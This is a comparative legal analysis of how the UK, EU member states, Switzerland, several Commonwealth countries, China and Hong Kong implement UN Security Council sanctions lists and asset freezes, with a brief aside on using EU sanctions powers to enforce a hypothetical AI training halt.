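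Parallel Parliament's *Sanctions and Anti-Money Laundering Bill [HL]*, a copy of the debates, records a minister's defence of the difference. He told the Lords that once the Council has agreed on sanctions, Britain must implement them or break international law. That justifies a lighter procedure for the UN's own measures. He also said that hybrid regimes, in which ministers add British sanctions to the UN's, would go through the negative procedure too. His argument does not justify letting the British additions avoid a vote, because the obligation to the UN does not cover them.

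Someone designated by a British minister can ask for the designation to be revoked, and the minister must revoke it if the legal conditions are not met, but a person named by the UN can only ask the Secretary of State, under section 25, to use "best endeavours" to persuade the UN to remove the name. If the Secretary of State refuses, the person can go to the High Court, or the Court of Session in Scotland. The court reviews whether the refusal was lawful, as in any judicial review, and can award damages only if the minister acted in bad faith. The leading judgment on this framework is the High Court's in *Youssef* (2021).

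In March 2022, shortly after Russia invaded Ukraine, Parliament repealed ministers' duties to review their sanctions regularly and report on them. The Act still provides for an independent reviewer of asset freezes, but only for regulations with a counter-terrorism purpose beyond complying with international obligations. The ISIL and al-Qaida regulations exist only to comply with UN resolutions, so the reviewer does not cover them.

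### What ministers still have to do

Automatic adoption starts only after ministers have made regulations for the regime. Resolution 2653 of 21 October 2022 created the Council's sanctions on Haiti, including an asset freeze on a named gang leader. The British regulations came into force on 28 December, 68 days later. The Treasury's temporary power of 2017 could have covered up to 60 of those days, but Parliament had already repealed it. Section 1 would not have prevented ministers from acting sooner. The government told CAHDI in June 2022 that, before it has implemented a new resolution, it can at least refuse entry to the people concerned on the ground that their presence in Britain is not conducive to the public good.

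Sectoral measures also need a minister to decide which products they cover and what exceptions and licences apply. Officials can act more quickly on weapons through administrative decisions, because their licensing criteria already require them to refuse exports that would conflict with Britain's international obligations. The Act makes an exception for ships, which the UN sometimes lists much as it lists people. Section 7 allows regulations to refer to the UN's list of ships as it changes, but does not require ministers to do this. When UN sanctions on Iran returned in September 2025, ministers had to take their own measures that month and in October.

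Ending a regime also requires a minister to act. The government told CAHDI that if the Council does not renew sanctions, the UK regulations normally stay in force until ministers revoke them. This may do little harm for an asset freeze that follows the UN list, since an empty list freezes no one's assets. But a ban on goods can keep binding exporters after the Council has dropped it. Leftover provisions are also easy to overlook. The Council ended its Eritrea sanctions in November 2018, but a December 2023 copy of the Linking Regulations still has the Eritrea entry, which no longer has any effect, even though every other pair has been deleted.

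### Islands and overseas territories

None of this applies automatically in the Cayman Islands or the British Virgin Islands, which matter a great deal to anyone trying to freeze hidden money. The government's account to CAHDI describes several different routes:

- For most of the fourteen Overseas Territories, ministers extend the British regulations by Order in Council.
- Bermuda and Gibraltar use their own legislation.
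- So do Jersey and Guernsey, which are Crown Dependencies, self-governing islands that are not part of the United Kingdom.
- The Isle of Man, the other Crown Dependency, can copy regulations that Britain made because it left the EU, but needs a British Order in Council for a new UN regime.

The delay in extending regulations beyond Britain varies widely. The Linking Regulations applied in Britain from 1 April 2017 but in certain territories only from 2 November. For Libya, the Order for the territories came into force on 15 January 2021, about two weeks after the British regulations. For Haiti, the Orders for the territories and the Isle of Man took effect on the same day as the British regulations. Once an Order has extended regulations with the "for the time being named" formula, a new UN name should bind a bank in the Cayman Islands as quickly as one in London. But a new regime can still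 take effect at different times in different places, which leaves time to move money.

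## The European Union: two Council acts and national stopgaps

British banks had to wait for the European Union because it implements UN sanctions in two steps. The Council of the European Union (the EU Council) adopts a foreign-policy decision and then a regulation. The freeze takes effect in all 27 member countries on the same day, usually some time after the UN imposes it, and several countries have passed their own laws to cover the gap.

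### The foreign-policy decision

The EU Council first adopts a decision under Article 29 of the Treaty on European Union, which lets it define the Union's position on a country or a theme. Any member state can propose a decision, and so can the High Representative, the official in charge of EU foreign policy. The High Representative's staff usually write the first draft of a sanctions decision. Diplomats from the national delegations in Brussels settle the wording, and ministers often approve it in writing without meeting.

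Every member government has to agree to the Council decision. A government can abstain and make a formal declaration, in which case it does not have to apply the decision but accepts that the decision commits the Union. Abstaining makes little difference for UN sanctions, because the state still has the same duty under the Charter. If one government vetoed the decision, the other 26 would have to implement the resolution individually or breach the Charter. The EU sometimes adds its own sanctions to the same text, and a dispute over those can delay the UN sanctions too. Once a regime exists, the treaty allows the Council to pass implementing decisions by qualified majority, so it can add new UN names without unanimity.

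### The regulation

An Article 29 decision does not bind banks. If it calls for cutting economic or financial relations, Article 215 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires the EU Council to adopt "the necessary measures". The High Representative and the European Commission, the EU's executive, jointly propose the measures. The EU Council can adopt them by a qualified majority of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. It only has to inform the European Parliament.

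The opening lines of such a regulation follow the same order. *Council Regulation (EU) 2024/1739* (2024), which amends the EU's own sanctions over Ukraine, cites Article 215, then the foreign-policy decision behind it, then the joint proposal. Ministers have already agreed on the policy, so the second vote seldom causes trouble. Drafting takes longer, because a regulation needs definitions, exceptions and annexes that a foreign-policy decision can leave out.

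A regulation applies in every member state once it enters into force, usually on the day the Official Journal publishes it or the day after. No national parliament or ministry has to act, either then or when the regulation ends. According to Sweden's June 2026 account to CAHDI, an EU regulation stops applying when its period runs out or the EU repeals it, whereas British regulations normally last until ministers revoke them.

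The regulation also fills in much of what a UN resolution leaves open. MONEYVAL (2024), a Council of Europe committee that checks countries against FATF's standards, reviewed how evaluators had treated EU law in its member countries. It notes that the EU's main al-Qaida regulation requires people who hold frozen money to report it to the authorities. Anyone who freezes money in good faith to comply with the regulation is not liable for it unless they were negligent. National authorities can release frozen money for basic expenses.

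### What stays with the member states

Member states decide under their own immigration laws which foreigners to admit, so the EU imposes a travel ban through the Article 29 decision alone and leaves border officials to apply it. Sweden told CAHDI that it has needed no new law for this since joining the EU, because its existing rules already cover people under sanctions. According to *Sanctions 2026*, a guide by practising lawyers (Rockborn, Kan and Sundstedt, 2026), member states also implement certain arms embargoes themselves, usually by refusing export licences.

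National authorities also license exceptions to EU bans. In Sweden, the National Board of Trade and the Inspectorate of Strategic Products normally decide whether an exporter may ship embargoed goods.

The member states also set the penalties, although an EU directive of 2024 now lays down common minimum standards. Sweden implemented it with a new International Sanctions Act, *Lag om internationella sanktioner* (Svensk författningssamling, 2025). An intentional or grossly negligent breach can bring up to three years in prison, and a serious intentional one between two and six years. The previous maximums were two and four years. Seventeen authorities, including the coast guard and the pensions agency, must tell the police or prosecutors if they have reason to think someone has broken the Act.

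### Al-Qaida names and the Commission's annex

The EU has a quicker procedure for al-Qaida and ISIL. Council Regulation 881/2002 imposes the freeze, and Annex I lists the people it applies to. Article 7 allows the Commission to change that annex itself, so adding a new name from the UN list doesn't require a vote by ministers or a joint proposal.

Under Article 7a, once the sanctions committee has listed someone and supplied its reasons, the Commission adds the name to the EU list without warning the person, who might otherwise empty the account. It then sends the person the reasons and invites comments, a step that the EU introduced after the Court of Justice annulled its freeze of Yassin Kadi's funds. The Commission also publishes a notice in the Official Journal. The European Union's *Notice for the attention of Sami Jasim Muhammad Jaata Al-Jaburi* (2026) explained how an Iraqi whom the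 UN had just listed could request frozen funds for essential needs.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/819* (2026) added Al-Jaburi to the annex of Regulation 881/2002, amending that regulation for the 355th time. The 243rd amendment dates from March 2016, so the Commission has averaged about eleven a year since. These acts are routine and do not need a commissioner's signature. When the European Commission (2026) deleted the Syrian group Al-Nusrah Front from the annex on 9 March, a director-general, a senior civil servant, signed on behalf of the Commission's President. The deletion also shows that names do not leave the EU list automatically.

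This procedure does not cover every UN regime. For the Taliban, for example, the EU Council decides on names itself.

### Why the EU is late

MONEYVAL reports that evaluators found the EU too slow to meet FATF's standard of freezing "without delay" for both al-Qaida and Taliban listings. They said this was because the Commission consults its own departments before it acts and translators must put each entry into all 24 official languages. The 360th al-Qaida amendment, of August 2026, has a different title in each language, and the Spanish version is the Commission's *Reglamento de Ejecución (UE) 2026/1965 de la Comisión* (2026). The Commission has introduced an expedited procedure, but the evaluators still found a gap between the UN and EU listing dates.

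Because the UN publishes the name first, the target may learn of the listing while he can still move his money. Some evaluators said this in practice gives him notice, which defeats the purpose of listing him without warning. A bank that blocked his account before the EU added him to the regulation's annex would lack the regulation's protection.

Freezes under Resolution 1373 do not have this problem, because the EU draws up its own list and the freezes apply as soon as it decides on them.

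The UN committee listed al-Jaburi on Thursday 26 March 2026. The next day, according to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Sanctions Notice* (2026), Britain added him to its published list, although British regulations had already covered him from the moment the committee acted. The Commission did not adopt its amendment until Wednesday 1 April, so for six days EU law did not require any bank in the Union to freeze his money.

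### Sweden's interim freezes

Sweden's financial regulator, Finansinspektionen, froze all his funds and economic resources on the Friday. Its order, *Interimistiskt beslut om frysning* (2026) ("interim decision on freezing"), also forbade anyone to make money available to him and took effect immediately.

The power dates from Svensk författningssamling's *Lag om ändring i lagen (1996:95) om vissa internationella sanktioner* (2023), which amended Sweden's previous sanctions law and came into force on 1 January 2024. The 2025 Act kept the power as section 20. If the Security Council or a sanctions committee orders a freeze that the EU will implement by amending an existing regulation, Finansinspektionen must order the same freeze as soon as possible and announce the order in the official gazette. The order ends when the EU has acted.

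The statute uses the word "ska" ("shall"), so the regulator has no choice, and it gave only brief reasons for its decision on al-Jaburi. It repeated the committee's allegation that he oversaw ISIL's finances and took part in smuggling oil products, without examining the evidence. It confirmed only that the committee had ordered a freeze, that the EU already had a regulation for this regime, and that the EU had not yet added him. A department head and a lawyer signed the decision electronically. This is close to automatic adoption, but officials still have to act.

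The dates of the other orders reflect that. When the UN listed the Haitian Prophane Victor on Friday 27 September 2024, Finansinspektionen froze his assets the following Monday. It took two days to freeze the assets of Abubakar Swalleh, a Ugandan, in June 2025, and one day each for the Haitian gang Gran Grif in July 2025 and a man listed under the Sudan regime in February 2026. The regulator also used the power when the UN's Iran list returned in autumn 2025.

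A listed person can appeal to the administrative court in Stockholm within three weeks of receiving the decision. In al-Jaburi's case the EU acted five days after the Swedish order, so the order would have ended long before that deadline. Any serious challenge would have to contest the EU's listing. Sweden told CAHDI in June 2026 that it knew of no relevant case law. The government, or an authority it chooses, can grant exemptions from an interim freeze in individual cases.

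The orders bind everyone in Sweden, including people and firms that Finansinspektionen does not supervise, and breaking one is a crime. But Swedish sanctions law contains no duty to screen customers, as Rockborn and colleagues note. A bank must not pay al-Jaburi, but it can decide how to find out whether he is a customer. Most banks screen anyway, because gross negligence can be a crime.

Section 20 covers only freezes, not arms embargoes or bans on goods. It also applies only where the EU already has a regulation to amend. When the Security Council creates a new regime, as it did for Haiti in 2022, Finansinspektionen cannot act until the EU adopts the first regulation.

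### A decree that parliament votes on afterwards

The 2025 Act has another procedure for sanctions that do not apply directly in Sweden, which the government describes to CAHDI as the fallback if the EU fails to implement UN sanctions. Under section 15, the government decrees that the Act applies to a particular Security Council decision. Under section 17, it can then issue the prohibitions, duties and restrictions in that decision. These also apply to contracts signed earlier, unless the government provides otherwise.

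The section 15 decree has to go to the Riksdag, the Swedish parliament, for approval. It lapses in any of these cases:

- the government does not submit it within one month of making it;
- the Riksdag votes against it;
- the Riksdag does not consider it within two months of receiving it, not counting any recess longer than a month.

A decree can therefore be in force for about three months without a vote, or longer over the summer, but after that it needs a majority. This check is stricter than in Britain or the United States, where measures implementing UN sanctions can stay in force without any vote.

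In another respect, the Swedish power is wider than the American one, which covers only what the Security Council has decided. Svensk författningssamling shows that the Swedish government can also implement the Council's recommendations. When the Security Council lifts a measure, the Act requires the government to repeal the matching rules as soon as possible and to the same extent.

### Estonia, Latvia and the Netherlands

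Other member states have dealt with the gap in their own ways. Estonia's International Sanctions Act defines international sanctions to include those imposed by the EU Council or by a Security Council resolution. In Latvia, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs says that everyone must comply with international sanctions, and it lists the Security Council among the bodies that can adopt them. Under that wording, a Latvian bank apparently must act on a UN listing without waiting for the EU or a Latvian regulator.

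The Dutch system leaves more to ministers. Its Sanctions Act of 1977, under which customs unloaded the vodka in Rotterdam, grew out of the UN's 1968 sanctions on Rhodesia. According to Chambers' *Sanctions 2026* (2026), ministers make regulations under the Act to help supervise and enforce sanctions domestically. When sanctions rest on a non-binding recommendation or require the Netherlands to make choices, the government may use an Order in Council instead. The government has proposed replacing the Act with an International Sanctions Act. Bennink, Webb and colleagues (2026), in *Sanctions 2026*, date the first public draft to the summer of 2024 and the latest amended draft to 17 June 2026. Parliament had scheduled a debate for September.

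A listed person with accounts in several EU countries might therefore find them blocked on different days. Money in a country with no stopgap would stay available longest, and any EU bank could accept a transfer from there until the bank's national law or the EU regulation applied.

### Records instead of a freeze

The EU could have closed the gap for all 27 states in its new anti-money-laundering law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2024), which will apply from July 2027. Article 27 has the promising title "Temporary measures for customers subject to UN financial sanctions". It covers exactly the right period, from the moment the UN's sanctions become public until the EU's apply. But it does not require anyone to freeze anything. During that time, firms only have to keep records of:

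- the funds or other assets they manage for the customer when the UN sanctions become public;
- the transactions the customer attempts;
- the transactions the firm carries out for the customer.

The last item shows that the drafters expected some money to leave. The records should help investigators trace it, and the EU can still freeze whatever remains when its own listing takes effect. This is a weak substitute for an immediate freeze when a terrorist financier can move his money abroad within hours.

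Article 27 is also narrower than the Swedish power. It applies to firms listed in the regulation, such as banks, lawyers and estate agents, while a Swedish interim freeze binds everyone. It covers the al-Qaida sanctions and their successors, Resolution 1373, and sanctions against the spread of weapons of mass destruction. It leaves out the sanctions on Haiti and Sudan, for which Finansinspektionen has already issued interim freezes. However, it extends to companies that a listed person controls or in which listed people together own more than half.

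Article 26 of the same regulation will require banks and other financial institutions to check their customers against sanctions lists whenever there is a new designation, which will give Swedish banks the screening duty that their national law lacks. However, the regulation defines "targeted financial sanctions" as those that the EU has adopted under Articles 29 and 215 of its treaties, so a new name on the UN list alone does not trigger the check. Banks will still have to watch the UN list to keep the records that Article 27 requires. Article 27 does not forbid member states to go further, so Sweden can presumably keep its interim freezes.

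### What Article 215 covers

Article 215 allows two kinds of measure, both of which need a foreign-policy decision first. Paragraph 1 covers the "interruption or reduction, in part or completely, of economic and financial relations" with countries outside the EU. Paragraph 2 covers "restrictive measures" against people, companies, groups and other non-state bodies. Together they can be used for asset freezes, trade embargoes and bans on loans, investment, shipping or technical services.

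Paragraph 2 is fairly new. Before December 2009, the EU used Articles 60 and 301, which dealt with sanctions on foreign countries. Al-Qaida's members did not govern a country, so to freeze their assets the ministers added Article 308, a general clause for objectives that the treaty gave no specific power to pursue. Sweden's 2023 penalty clause, published in Svensk författningssamling, still had to name these combinations of articles because regulations adopted under them remained in force.

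The EU still has difficulty sanctioning people whose activities are entirely inside the EU. MONEYVAL notes that under the EU's system for Resolution 1373, listed EU nationals are subject to closer police and judicial cooperation but not to an asset freeze. Article 75 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union would allow the EU to freeze their assets to prevent terrorism. That requires ordinary legislation, passed jointly by the European Parliament and the EU Council, and MONEYVAL found in its evaluation of Hungary that the Commission had not proposed any.

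This division between foreign policy and domestic regulation would matter if governments declared an AI halt. Article 215 could support a ban on selling chips to a country that ignored the halt, or a freeze on a foreign developer's assets. It would be a much worse fit for a rule forbidding every company in Europe to train a large model, because that rule concerns what companies do at home. Paragraph 2 arguably has no nationality limit, so the EU might be able to list European developers by name. However, this would make each developer a target of sanctions before it had broken any rule, and freezing its bank account would not legally require it to stop training.

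The EU normally regulates business inside its own market under Article 114, the legal basis of Regulation 2024/1624. The Commission proposed that regulation in July 2021, and the European Parliament and the EU Council adopted it in May 2024, three years before it applies. Parliament and the Council can legislate much faster in an emergency, but not in the six days the Commission took to add al-Jaburi to an annex.

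## Laws that adopt the UN list as soon as it changes

Since 6 p.m. on 4 March 2016, changes to the UN list have taken effect in Swiss law immediately, without anyone having to sign them. The government provided for this in a two-sentence clause in its sanctions ordinances, which covers only the names on the list. In Sweden, the regulator usually takes a day or more to sign an interim freeze.

### The Embargo Act

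Switzerland is outside the EU and joined the UN only in 2002. Until 2003, it based its sanctions directly on a constitutional article about protecting the country's interests, according to *Legal basis* by the State Secretariat for Economic Affairs (SECO), which runs most of the sanctions system. The Swiss Federal Assembly's *Federal Act on the Implementation of International Sanctions* (2002), known as the Embargo Act, replaced that arrangement on 1 January 2003.

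In the Act, parliament set general rules on matters such as inspections and penalties. It left the sanctions themselves to the Federal Council, the seven-member Swiss government, which imposes them by ordinance. The Federal Council may implement sanctions ordered by the UN, by the Organisation for Security and Co-operation in Europe, or by Switzerland's "most significant trading partners", which in practice means the EU. A deliberate breach can lead to up to a year in prison, or up to five years in serious cases, and a negligent breach can lead to a fine of up to 100,000 francs. The government tells parliament how it has used the Act through its reports on foreign economic policy, but parliament has no vote on individual ordinances.

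Switzerland used to list sanctioned people and companies in annexes, which its economics department could change without going back to the full government. On 2 March 2016 the department added eleven people and one company to the annex on al-Qaida and the Taliban, with effect from 6 p.m. the next day. The financial regulator, FINMA, announced this in a notice that VQF, an association that passes such notices on to financial firms, circulated as *Änderung des Anhangs 2 der Verordnung vom 2. Oktober 2000* (2016). An official still had to approve each change, but on 4 March the Federal Council abolished that step for UN names.

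### Two sentences in each ordinance

According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, fifteen Swiss ordinances contained UN names at the time. The ordinance of 4 March 2016 added the automatic-adoption clause to existing ordinances, and the government has included it in new ones since. It appears, for example, as Article 8a of the Swiss Federal Council's *Verordnung über Massnahmen gegenüber Eritrea* (2010). Under its first sentence, Switzerland "adopted automatically" the lists of people, companies and organisations that the Security Council or its responsible committee "has issued or updated". Under the second, the entries are not published in either of Switzerland's official law collections, the chronological or the consolidated. The annex contains a note that it corresponds to the UN's lists, with directions to the UN website.

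The clause applies to updates as well as new lists, so it also covers removals and corrections. It has the same effect as Britain's "for the time being named", but a weaker legal basis. Britain's formula rests on a statutory duty, while the Embargo Act does not mention automatic adoption. The Federal Council made the rule by ordinance and could repeal it the same way.

Switzerland's current al-Qaida rules are in the Federal Council's *Verordnung über Massnahmen gegenüber bestimmten Personen, Gruppen, Unternehmen und Organisationen* (2025), in force since 15 May 2025. When the UN adds a person to its list, the ordinance automatically prohibits anyone from selling them weapons or giving them military training, bars them from entering or crossing Switzerland, and freezes their money and property. The freeze extends to companies they own or control and to people acting on their instructions,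 even if the UN has not listed those companies or people.

### The hour at which a listing takes effect

On Thursday 26 March 2026, the committee made its decision on Sami al-Jaburi, the Iraqi whose money EU law left untouched for six days. According to a FINMA notice circulated by VQF (2026), the change applied directly in Switzerland, and SECO updated its public database, SESAM, on Friday 27 March. The Swiss government's announcement that day, *Sanctions* (2026), said that changes to UN lists enter into force "without delay", a stock sentence the government was still using in September.

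These announcements do not state a time because Switzerland does not set one. The freeze began when the committee's decision took effect in New York. If that was at 5 p.m., it was 10 p.m. in Zurich, and any decision after 7 p.m. in New York would have fallen on Friday in Switzerland. The committee's notices to governments do not establish the time either. One from August 2026 gives only a date for its amendments, "18/08/2026" (UN Security Council, 2026).

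When the Swiss economics department changes a list itself, it sets the hour at which the change takes effect. On 9 March 2026 it changed the names listed under the Iran ordinance, with effect from 11 p.m. on 10 March, according to another notice passed on by VQF (2026). This gives banks time to prepare their systems, which they can't do for a UN committee decision they haven't heard about.

SECO usually enters a change in SESAM one working day after the UN notifies it. The committee's amendment of 21 May 2026, for example, was in the database on 22 May, according to VQF's *Aktualisierte Sanktionsmeldung* (2026). Weekends make the gap longer. The committee changed the list on Friday 27 February 2026, and the change was already law over the weekend, but SECO entered it in SESAM only on Monday 2 March. FINMA's notice, which VQF also circulated, is dated Tuesday 3 March.

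This matters because the UN list is the binding one, so a bank that screens its customers only against SECO's database, SESAM, can miss a person whose money it is already forbidden to release. FATF's *Measures to combat money laundering and the financing of terrorism and proliferation* (2016), a review of Switzerland, describes the database as a source of information only. It concludes that a UN listing takes effect immediately, though the ordinance was so new that its example was a single listing from later that March. It also reports weaknesses in how financial firms applied the lists.

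A bank that holds a listed person's money must report it to SECO without delay, giving its value and the names of the beneficiaries. SECO can also have officials enter a block in the land register, or seize or seal luxury goods.

### What still needs an ordinance

As Baker McKenzie noted in 2016, the Federal Council kept the power to decide the substantive provisions, so a new kind of ban binds nobody in Switzerland until the Council amends an ordinance or writes a new one.

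North Korea shows how much that leaves to do. Resolution 2321 of November 2016 added a long series of restrictions, and Switzerland reported on them paragraph by paragraph in the Permanent Mission of Switzerland to the UN's *Note verbale dated 1 March 2017*. Changes to the list of people and entities, then 39 and 42 strong, applied directly. Most of the rest needed an amendment of 22 February 2017, under which:

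- each North Korean mission, and each of its diplomats, could have only one bank account in Switzerland, and banks had to close the others by 31 March;
- nobody could buy statues from North Korea or sell it new helicopters and ships;
- Swiss firms could not insure North Korean vessels, unless SECO granted an exemption in line with the committee's decisions;
- scientific and technical cooperation with people representing North Korea stopped, except in medicine.

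The government also extended its list of luxury goods, since the Security Council had clarified the term. It issued no instructions on the resolution's provisions about the luggage of people travelling to and from North Korea, because no airline flew there directly from Switzerland and check-in staff could not always know a passenger's final destination. It asked the committee for clearer guidance.

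This work delayed the substantive measures by 84 days, and those in the previous North Korea resolution by 77 days, based on the dates in Mondaq's *Tighter Sanctions Against North Korea* (2016).

The Swiss government chose how much to adopt automatically, and the technique would have allowed it to adopt more. In December 2016 the North Korea committee published its own list of goods with both civilian and military uses. An ordinance could have referred to that list directly, as it did for names. Switzerland instead copied the items into an annex, which at least lets officials fit them to the national product lists. Exemptions are not adopted automatically either. If the Security Council relaxes a freeze for aid agencies without removing anyone from the list, the Swiss rule stays the same until the Federal Council changes it.

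### Australia, New Zealand, Singapore and Canada

Four countries with British legal traditions get a similar result in two stages. Their statutes mention no list, but they empower the executive to make regulations, which refer to the people whom the Security Council or a committee has designated. The executive therefore has to make a new regulation for each new sanctions regime, but normally not for each name added to an existing one.

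Australia's Charter of the United Nations Act 1945 allows regulations for "giving effect to decisions" that the Council has made under Chapter VII and that Article 25 requires Australia to carry out. This wording is slightly more exact than Britain's because it ties the power to the duty in the Charter. The Act also addresses two problems that arose elsewhere: regulations lapse when Article 25 no longer requires Australia to carry out the decision behind them, and a later Act of Parliament can override them only expressly. That second rule would have made it harder to slip something like the Byrd Amendment into a procurement bill.

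New Zealand's United Nations Act 1946 closely follows the British Act of that year. It lets the government make whatever regulations appear "necessary or expedient" for applying the Council's measures effectively. The Terrorism Suppression Act 2002 treats people on the UN's terrorist lists as designated in New Zealand without a separate decision by the prime minister.

Singapore's United Nations Act 2001 uses "necessary or expedient" too, but gives the power to make regulations to a minister. The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the central bank and financial regulator, issues separate regulations for financial institutions. Both sets define their targets by the UN's designations, so a bank and a shipping firm should have to comply with a new listing at the same time.

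Canada's United Nations Act also uses the phrase "necessary or expedient", and the cabinet makes regulations under it. The al-Qaida and Taliban regulations covered anyone the UN committee listed, without a Canadian decision on the individual. This was the central complaint when Abousfian Abdelrazik, a Canadian citizen on the list, took his government to court.

Liechtenstein is closer to the Swiss model. Its government has introduced automatic adoption of the UN's lists. The country's financial intelligence unit, Stabsstelle FIU, gave firms a direct link to the UN's list in its *Newsletter „Internationale Sanktionen“* (2026) after the committee amended four entries in August.

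### Names that nobody at home has checked

Under any of these laws, a Security Council committee can make an ordinary bank transfer a crime in a country that had no part in the decision. Switzerland, for example, sat on the Council in 2023 and 2024 but has no seat now. The usual answer to this objection is that the committee supplies only a name. Swiss institutions decided the consequences of a listing, the exceptions and the maximum prison sentence, and Switzerland could not lawfully refuse the name anyway under Article 25 of the UN Charter.

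This is a good answer as long as the list keeps its purpose. But the Council can widen a list, and the domestic rule then widens with it. In 2015 the Council extended the al-Qaida regime to ISIL. Until May 2025, Switzerland applied that list under an ordinance whose title mentioned only Usama bin Laden, al-Qaida and the Taliban. Few people would object to freezing ISIL's money, but the Swiss government had accepted in advance any group the list might later include.

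Public notice is a weaker point of the Swiss system. A person can commit an offence by paying someone whose name has never appeared in officially published Swiss law. The names are easy to find, since the UN list and SESAM are online and anyone without internet access can order a printout from SECO. This suits a bank with screening software better than a slower gazette would. A landlord or car dealer is less likely to check, but the ban on providing money or other resources applies to them too. They have some protection, because the Embargo Act punishes only intent and negligence. It would be hard to call a dealer negligent for missing a name that the committee had added an hour earlier.

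Mistaken identity can mean that the committee has listed the wrong person, or that a bank has blocked a customer who shares a listed person's name. Swiss officials cannot catch the first kind of mistake before the freeze begins. For the second, FATF's evaluators reported that a firm in doubt can ask SECO, which checks official sources to see whether the customer is the person on the list. Corrections to an entry also apply at once, so a bank that notices a newly added birth date can release a namesake's money the same day. Neither the Embargo Act nor the al-Qaida ordinance has a clause like the American and British ones that protect a firm from being sued for freezing money in good faith, so a cautious bank faces legal risk whether or not it freezes the money.

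SECO can license the release of frozen money to prevent hardship, honour an existing contract or satisfy a claim that a court has already decided. It must first consult the foreign and finance departments and, where the rules require it, notify the sanctions committee and follow the committee's decisions. The migration authority can let a listed person into the country for court proceedings. Aid from the UN, the organisations that work with it and certain other humanitarian groups needs no licence.

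The least satisfactory reply is that people can seek review afterwards. A person can appeal a Swiss ruling, such as SECO's refusal to release money for rent, through the ordinary federal procedure, but a UN listing is not a Swiss ruling. Someone Switzerland has sanctioned independently of the UN can ask the economics department to remove their name, while a person on the UN list has to apply to the UN.

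Before 2016, Swiss authorities put names into the annexes themselves, but this did not necessarily give listed people much protection. Youssef Nada and Khalaf Al-Dulimi, who both took Switzerland to the European Court of Human Rights over UN listings, came under sanctions years earlier under that system. The authorities regarded the UN's decision as binding and did not examine whether it was right. A domestic step like this protects a listed person only if the official taking it is allowed to refuse.

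## China, Hong Kong and other states that act on government instruction

Mainland China has no general statute on UN sanctions, and its law does not automatically follow the UN list. The Foreign Ministry issues a notice telling other public bodies to carry out a resolution, and they do so using their own powers over banks, ports and visas. Hong Kong has a separate legal system and a specific law for implementing UN sanctions, but implementation there also depends on an instruction from the Foreign Ministry in Beijing.

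### Notices and trade bans on the mainland

Article 35 of China's Foreign Relations Law, in force since July 2023, is the closest to a general rule. It requires the state to implement binding resolutions under Chapter VII, the Foreign Ministry to issue notices, and organisations and individuals in China to comply with those notices. It sets no deadline for issuing a notice.

China's Ministry of Commerce and customs administration publish joint announcements for sectoral measures. On 5 August 2017 the Security Council banned North Korea's exports of coal, iron, lead and seafood in Resolution 2371. The two bodies announced an import ban on 14 August, and it took effect the next day. The announcement had a number, a date and a list of goods, so traders abroad could see exactly when the ban began, though not how officials had reached the decision.

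### The freezing rules of 2026

China freezes assets under its Anti-Money Laundering Law. According to Chambers' *Sanctions 2025* (2025), the legislature passed a revised version on 8 November 2024, which took effect on 1 January 2025. TRAFFIC's *China's New AML Law Takes Effect* summarises the law as requiring organisations and individuals to stop providing financial services to people under UN sanctions and to restrict transfers of their assets.

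A year later, the People's Bank of China (the central bank), the Foreign Ministry and six other agencies issued detailed rules, the *反洗钱特别预防措施管理办法* (2026) ("measures for the administration of special preventive measures against money laundering"). These came into force on 16 February 2026 and replaced rules from 2014 that covered only terrorist assets. Caixin's *China Issues New Asset-Freezing Rules Under Anti-Money Laundering Law* (2026) noted that China was facing closer scrutiny from international anti-money-laundering bodies at the time.

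The Measures apply to three lists: terrorists named by China's own counter-terrorism body, people the central bank considers a serious money-laundering risk, and targets of UN financial sanctions who appear in Foreign Ministry notices. Chinese banks therefore receive UN names through these notices. The Measures set no deadline for the ministry to issue a notice after a sanctions committee acts.

Once a person is listed, everyone must immediately stop providing money, assets or services to them, to anyone acting on their instructions, and to organisations they control. Nobody may warn the target first. Banks must check all their customers whenever a list changes, and also check the people their customers deal with. If a listed person owns an asset jointly with someone else and the shares can't be separated, the bank must freeze all of it. The law protects those who freeze assets lawfully,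 a protection that Swiss firms lack.

A bank may not lift a freeze on its own initiative, but it must do so immediately when the person is removed from the published list or when a check shows that the bank made a mistake.

People on the central bank's own list can ask for an administrative review and then sue, whereas those on the UN list can only apply for delisting under the Foreign Ministry's procedures. The Foreign Ministry also decides whether to release money for food, rent or medical bills.

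The Measures bind everyone in mainland China, as well as Chinese companies and their branches outside it, so a mainland bank's Hong Kong branch apparently has to freeze an account as soon as the ministry issues its notice, even if a bank incorporated in Hong Kong does not yet have to.

### Hong Kong's instruction from Beijing

Britain applied UN sanctions in Hong Kong through Orders in Council, which lapsed at midnight on 30 June 1997, when China resumed sovereignty. Their replacement, the Provisional Legislative Council's *United Nations Sanctions Ordinance* (1997), took effect on 18 July. Under the ordinance, the Chief Executive, who heads the Hong Kong government, "shall make regulations to give effect to a relevant instruction". The Foreign Ministry issues the instruction after the Security Council has called on China to apply a measure.

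Unlike the American and British laws, Hong Kong's United Nations Sanctions Ordinance imposes a duty, but it requires the Chief Executive to carry out Beijing's instructions rather than the Security Council's resolutions. Without an instruction, the Chief Executive has neither a duty nor the power to make regulations under the Ordinance.

Regulations can provide for up to seven years in prison and an unlimited fine. They can also exempt any person, product or transaction. Section 3(5) excludes them from the two ordinary procedures by which Hong Kong's legislature can amend or reject subordinate legislation, so the government does not have to lay them before the legislature.

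The Hong Kong Legislative Council's 2008 *Phase 2 Report of the Subcommittee to Examine the Implementation* describes the process. After the instruction arrives, Hong Kong officials draft a regulation and send it to Beijing for comment. The draft goes to the Executive Council, the Chief Executive's cabinet, only after Beijing has endorsed it. The government then publishes the regulation in the Gazette, and it normally takes effect that day.

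Hong Kong applies only UN sanctions. When legislators asked about American allegations that Huawei's chief financial officer had breached sanctions on Iran, an official replied that the city would not enforce unilateral US or EU sanctions, the South China Morning Post reported.

### The legislators' complaints

A group of legislators led by the barrister Margaret Ng spent years questioning this arrangement. The Hong Kong Legislative Council's *Report of the Subcommittee to Examine the Implementation in Hong Kong* (2007) records their objections. The regulations created serious crimes and wide powers of investigation without any vote, and legislators couldn't check whether a regulation matched its instruction because the government treated correspondence with Beijing as internal and confidential. The government instead offered a certificate from the Chief Secretary, Hong Kong's second-ranking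 official, confirming that Beijing had given an instruction.

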